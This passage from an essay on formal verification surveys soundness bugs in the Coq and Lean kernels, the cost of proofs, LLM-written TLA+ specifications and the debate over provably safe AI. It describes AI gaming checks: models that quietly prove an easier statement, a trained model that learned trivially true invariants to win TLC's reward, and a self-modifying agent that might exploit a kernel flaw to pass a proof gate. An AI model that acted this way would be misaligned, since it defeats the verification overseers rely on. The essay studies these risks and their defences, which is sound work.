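Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reaches a similar conclusion about Raft. It says the formal specification has prevented a great many errors, but argues that production code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though Fonseca and colleagues' results support it.

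### Errors in the proof checkers

The kernels that check proofs have errors too. Coq's developers keep a list of critical errors found since version 8.0. In September 2025, Rocq (2025) announced a release that fixed faults in the check on recursive functions. These faults had led to contradictions.

OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes another gap in that check. Coq lets two functions call each other, but to decide which parameters stay the same from call to call, the kernel checked only the calls a function makes to itself. If f called only g, and g called only f, the kernel found no such calls and treated every parameter as unchanging, even one that grew. Coq then accepted a recursion that never ends, which made it possible to define a number equal to its own successor and so prove any statement. The gap lasted from version 8.20 until 9.2.0.

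A separate error concerned universes, the levels into which Coq sorts types so that no type can contain itself. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, the kernel could stop enforcing a constraint between two levels, and a known paradox then gave a proof of a falsehood. Coq's command for listing the unproved assumptions behind a theorem listed none for this proof, so an auditor relying on it would have seen nothing wrong. Vasilev (2026), in *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, tracked the problem for the Linux distribution Fedora, which closed the case in October 2026 with version 9.3.0.

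People found several soundness errors in Lean in the summer of 2026, many with help from AI. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding the first. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited an error in Lean's kernel, which dropped some arguments before they had been checked when it built an auxiliary type for certain definitions. Lean's developers warned that the error could get past even comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people who might cheat. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 show that the developers had fixed five definite soundness errors by August.

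In September Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found with the company's internal models. One exploited the way the kernel stored earlier results. To check a proof, the kernel often has to calculate whether two expressions are equal, and its test sometimes fails to recognise that they are. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. However, it stored confirmed pairs in groups, so after confirming the first two it would also accept the third. Its results therefore depended on the order of the checks, and a specially built file could use this to derive a contradiction. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits of the same flaw.

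According to Lean's notes, all three errors require deliberately constructed input. They don't threaten a mathematician checking honest work, but they matter when proofs come from an untrusted source, such as a self-modifying agent that must submit proofs to a gate. If the agent searches for anything that makes the gate accept its change, it may find a flaw in the kernel more easily than a proof, and a false proof would let it install any program.

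Checking each proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces the risk. Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, but only in a version that was a week out of date. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account, which says that nanoda did check the argument the official kernel had skipped but missed the fault because of an unrelated bug of its own. The file was built to exploit both bugs. One of the September flaws was worse in this respect because nanoda had it too. Another depended on the memory management of the system that runs Lean's official kernel, so kernels built on other systems were unaffected.

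Proofs can also go wrong without any error in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a tiny proof of the theorem as valid, although the real proof is enormous. The tiny proof used a low-level function that extracts substrings. The function's executable code could behave differently from its definition in the logic, so a proof that relied on running it could reach a false conclusion. Trail of Bits found the problem while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

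### What proofs cost

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished proving that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, follows its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, written for the proof assistant Isabelle. The work took about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the proof, and most of the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

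Verdi's proof of Raft had similar proportions. Slides from the University of Washington give about 1,000 lines of implementation and 35,000 lines of proof, with some invariants still unproved at that point. The verified program ran only about 10% slower than etcd, a comparable unverified system that had suffered from consistency errors, so nearly all the added burden was the work of writing the proof. Few organisations could do that much work even once, and none could repeat it for a system that changes every day.

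AI has since made proofs far less work to produce. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a proof checked in Lean, and Trail of Bits mention a very large proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Claude. Invariants for real distributed systems have been harder, to judge by the TLAPS-Bench results. Still, a designer can now plausibly plan to re-prove a system correct after every update, which would have been unrealistic at the time of seL4.

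### Who writes the specification?

A kernel can reject a wrong proof, but no program can detect that a specification omits something its users wanted. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace the statement they were given with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. A valid proof of the easier statement then leaves the original unproved.

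Bisharat and colleagues asked 25 open-weight models and five proprietary ones to write TLA+ from English. The open-weight models came from the DeepSeek, LLaMA, Qwen, QwQ, Phi, Granite, GPT-OSS, CodeLLaMA, Mistral, Gemma and Starling-LM families. The table shows some of the open-weight models, with the prompting method that suited them best, and all five proprietary models. Each model had 26 specifications to write.

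| Model | Prompt | Correct syntax | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek r1:8b | Examples and guidance on structure | 15 | 14 |
| Qwen3:235b | Examples and guidance on structure | 21 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Examples and guidance on structure | 9 | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.3:70b | Examples and guidance on structure | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Examples only | 26 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Examples only | 24 | 3 |
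| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Examples only | 21 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Examples only | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Examples only | 20 | 1 |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models. The proprietary models never received the better prompt. With every other prompt, the open-weight models scored zero, but mostly because of faults in the test set-up, such as conflicting directories and missing modules, so those scores are weak evidence of the models' ability. None of the 30 models is close to the best available at the end of 2026. In the TraceFix experiments, most of the protocols that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 wrote passed TLC at the first attempt. However, the main properties to check were the same for every task, so the model seldom had to decide what a protocol should be required to do.

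*TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on this task, using TLC's verdicts as the reward. The model could learn to cheat by writing an invariant such as `TypeOK == TRUE`, which no state can violate. The researchers therefore altered each invariant slightly and ran TLC again. If a counter runs from 0 to N, changing the invariant `count \in 0..N` to `count \in 1..N` produces a violation, but no such change affects `TRUE`. The trained model solved 9 of 30 new problems, and all nine solutions passed this extra test. Another training method produced seven specifications that satisfied TLC, including one with an invariant that was always true.

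The test excludes empty requirements, but it doesn't show whether a requirement is the right one. For example, one invariant for the printer lock is that every agent is idle, waiting or holding. If we negate it, TLC reports a violation in the first state, so the invariant passes the test even though it allows both agents to hold the lock at once.

### The dispute over AI safety

Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark have proposed making powerful AI controllable by building it and the systems around it so that people can prove them safe. A related proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification under that model.

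Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such proofs will not be available for the threats that matter most, because a proof concerns a formal description and nobody knows how to write an adequate one for these threats. One proposal would have a DNA synthesiser carry a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would mean simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson adds that the simulation would have to start from measurements of a real body, and that even a perfect proof would not show that the physical machine matches its description.

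Dickson's example from engineering is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally checked software. The checks covered errors in the program but could not show whether the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing library, likes formal methods but thinks their advocates claim too much for them. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes three arguments. First, even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and treating its rounded arithmetic as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. Second, after proving a system safe relative to a model of the world, someone must still show that the model is accurate, and Hatfield-Dodds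 would rather spend that effort examining the threats directly. Third, AI could write verified software for people to use in place of general AI systems, but machine learning would still outperform such software at many tasks, and anyone could turn a helpful tool into an agent by running its suggestions in a loop.

In replying to Dickson, Omohundro accepts that most existing systems cannot be verified. He argues that engineers should design new ones so that their safety can be proved, and that the halting problem and Rice's theorem don't prevent this because nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. An untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof, and a simple trusted checker could test the proof with little computation. Omohundro's immediate aim is to build infrastructure that even a hostile AI could not break, such as software without security holes and hardware that leaks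 no secrets. This is a narrower goal than proving that an AI will behave well. People can already do such work but find it laborious, and Omohundro expected AI to make it fast and cheap.

Omohundro replied that science already has complete physical laws for everyday phenomena and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. Others objected that engineers rely on measurements at every level and have never derived something as ordinary as the freezing of water from the fundamental laws alone. Another reader thought Dickson had made the task too hard. Proving that a synthesiser will refuse to make certain known pathogens does not require simulating bodies, though it would offer no protection against an unknown pathogen.

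The events of 2026 support Omohundro's view on the cost of verification. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has now gone well beyond that. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to contribute little to modelling and specification before superintelligence. The TLA+ studies fit that expectation, but the AI models in them are too old to settle the question. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* cautions that investment in formal methods does not improve AI security unless somebody applies the tools to security problems.

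The field studies also support designing systems so that they can be proved correct. CompCert's proved part and the protocols that Fonseca and colleagues searched held up under long and determined testing. Hatfield-Dodds's point about parameters is a weaker objection to such designs, because a contract like SEVerA's constrains what a language model's output can do without requiring any reasoning about the model's parameters.

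But the same studies found errors at every boundary between verified code and the outside world, even when that boundary was a thin layer of code between a program and its network. A robot has such a boundary at every sensor and motor. Testers could at least recognise those errors, since everyone agrees that a database should not lose data. No system in the studies needed a definition of harm, so the studies don't show whether anyone can write one. They also don't resolve an objection that another participant raised with Omohundro. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown fault in a distant server would require a description of every system it might affect.

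Dickson's question about the machine on the table is harder to answer for systems that change after the proof, because an agent that has updated itself is no longer the one the proof described. Omohundro's scheme requires a new proof before each update, and AI can now write proofs easily enough to make this far more realistic than it was in 2024. The checker must then withstand a stream of proofs from a capable and possibly hostile author, and the summer's work on Lean shows how much effort that takes. Requiring a proof at each update also misses assumptions that fail because the people and programs around the agent have changed, since those changes don't trigger a new check.
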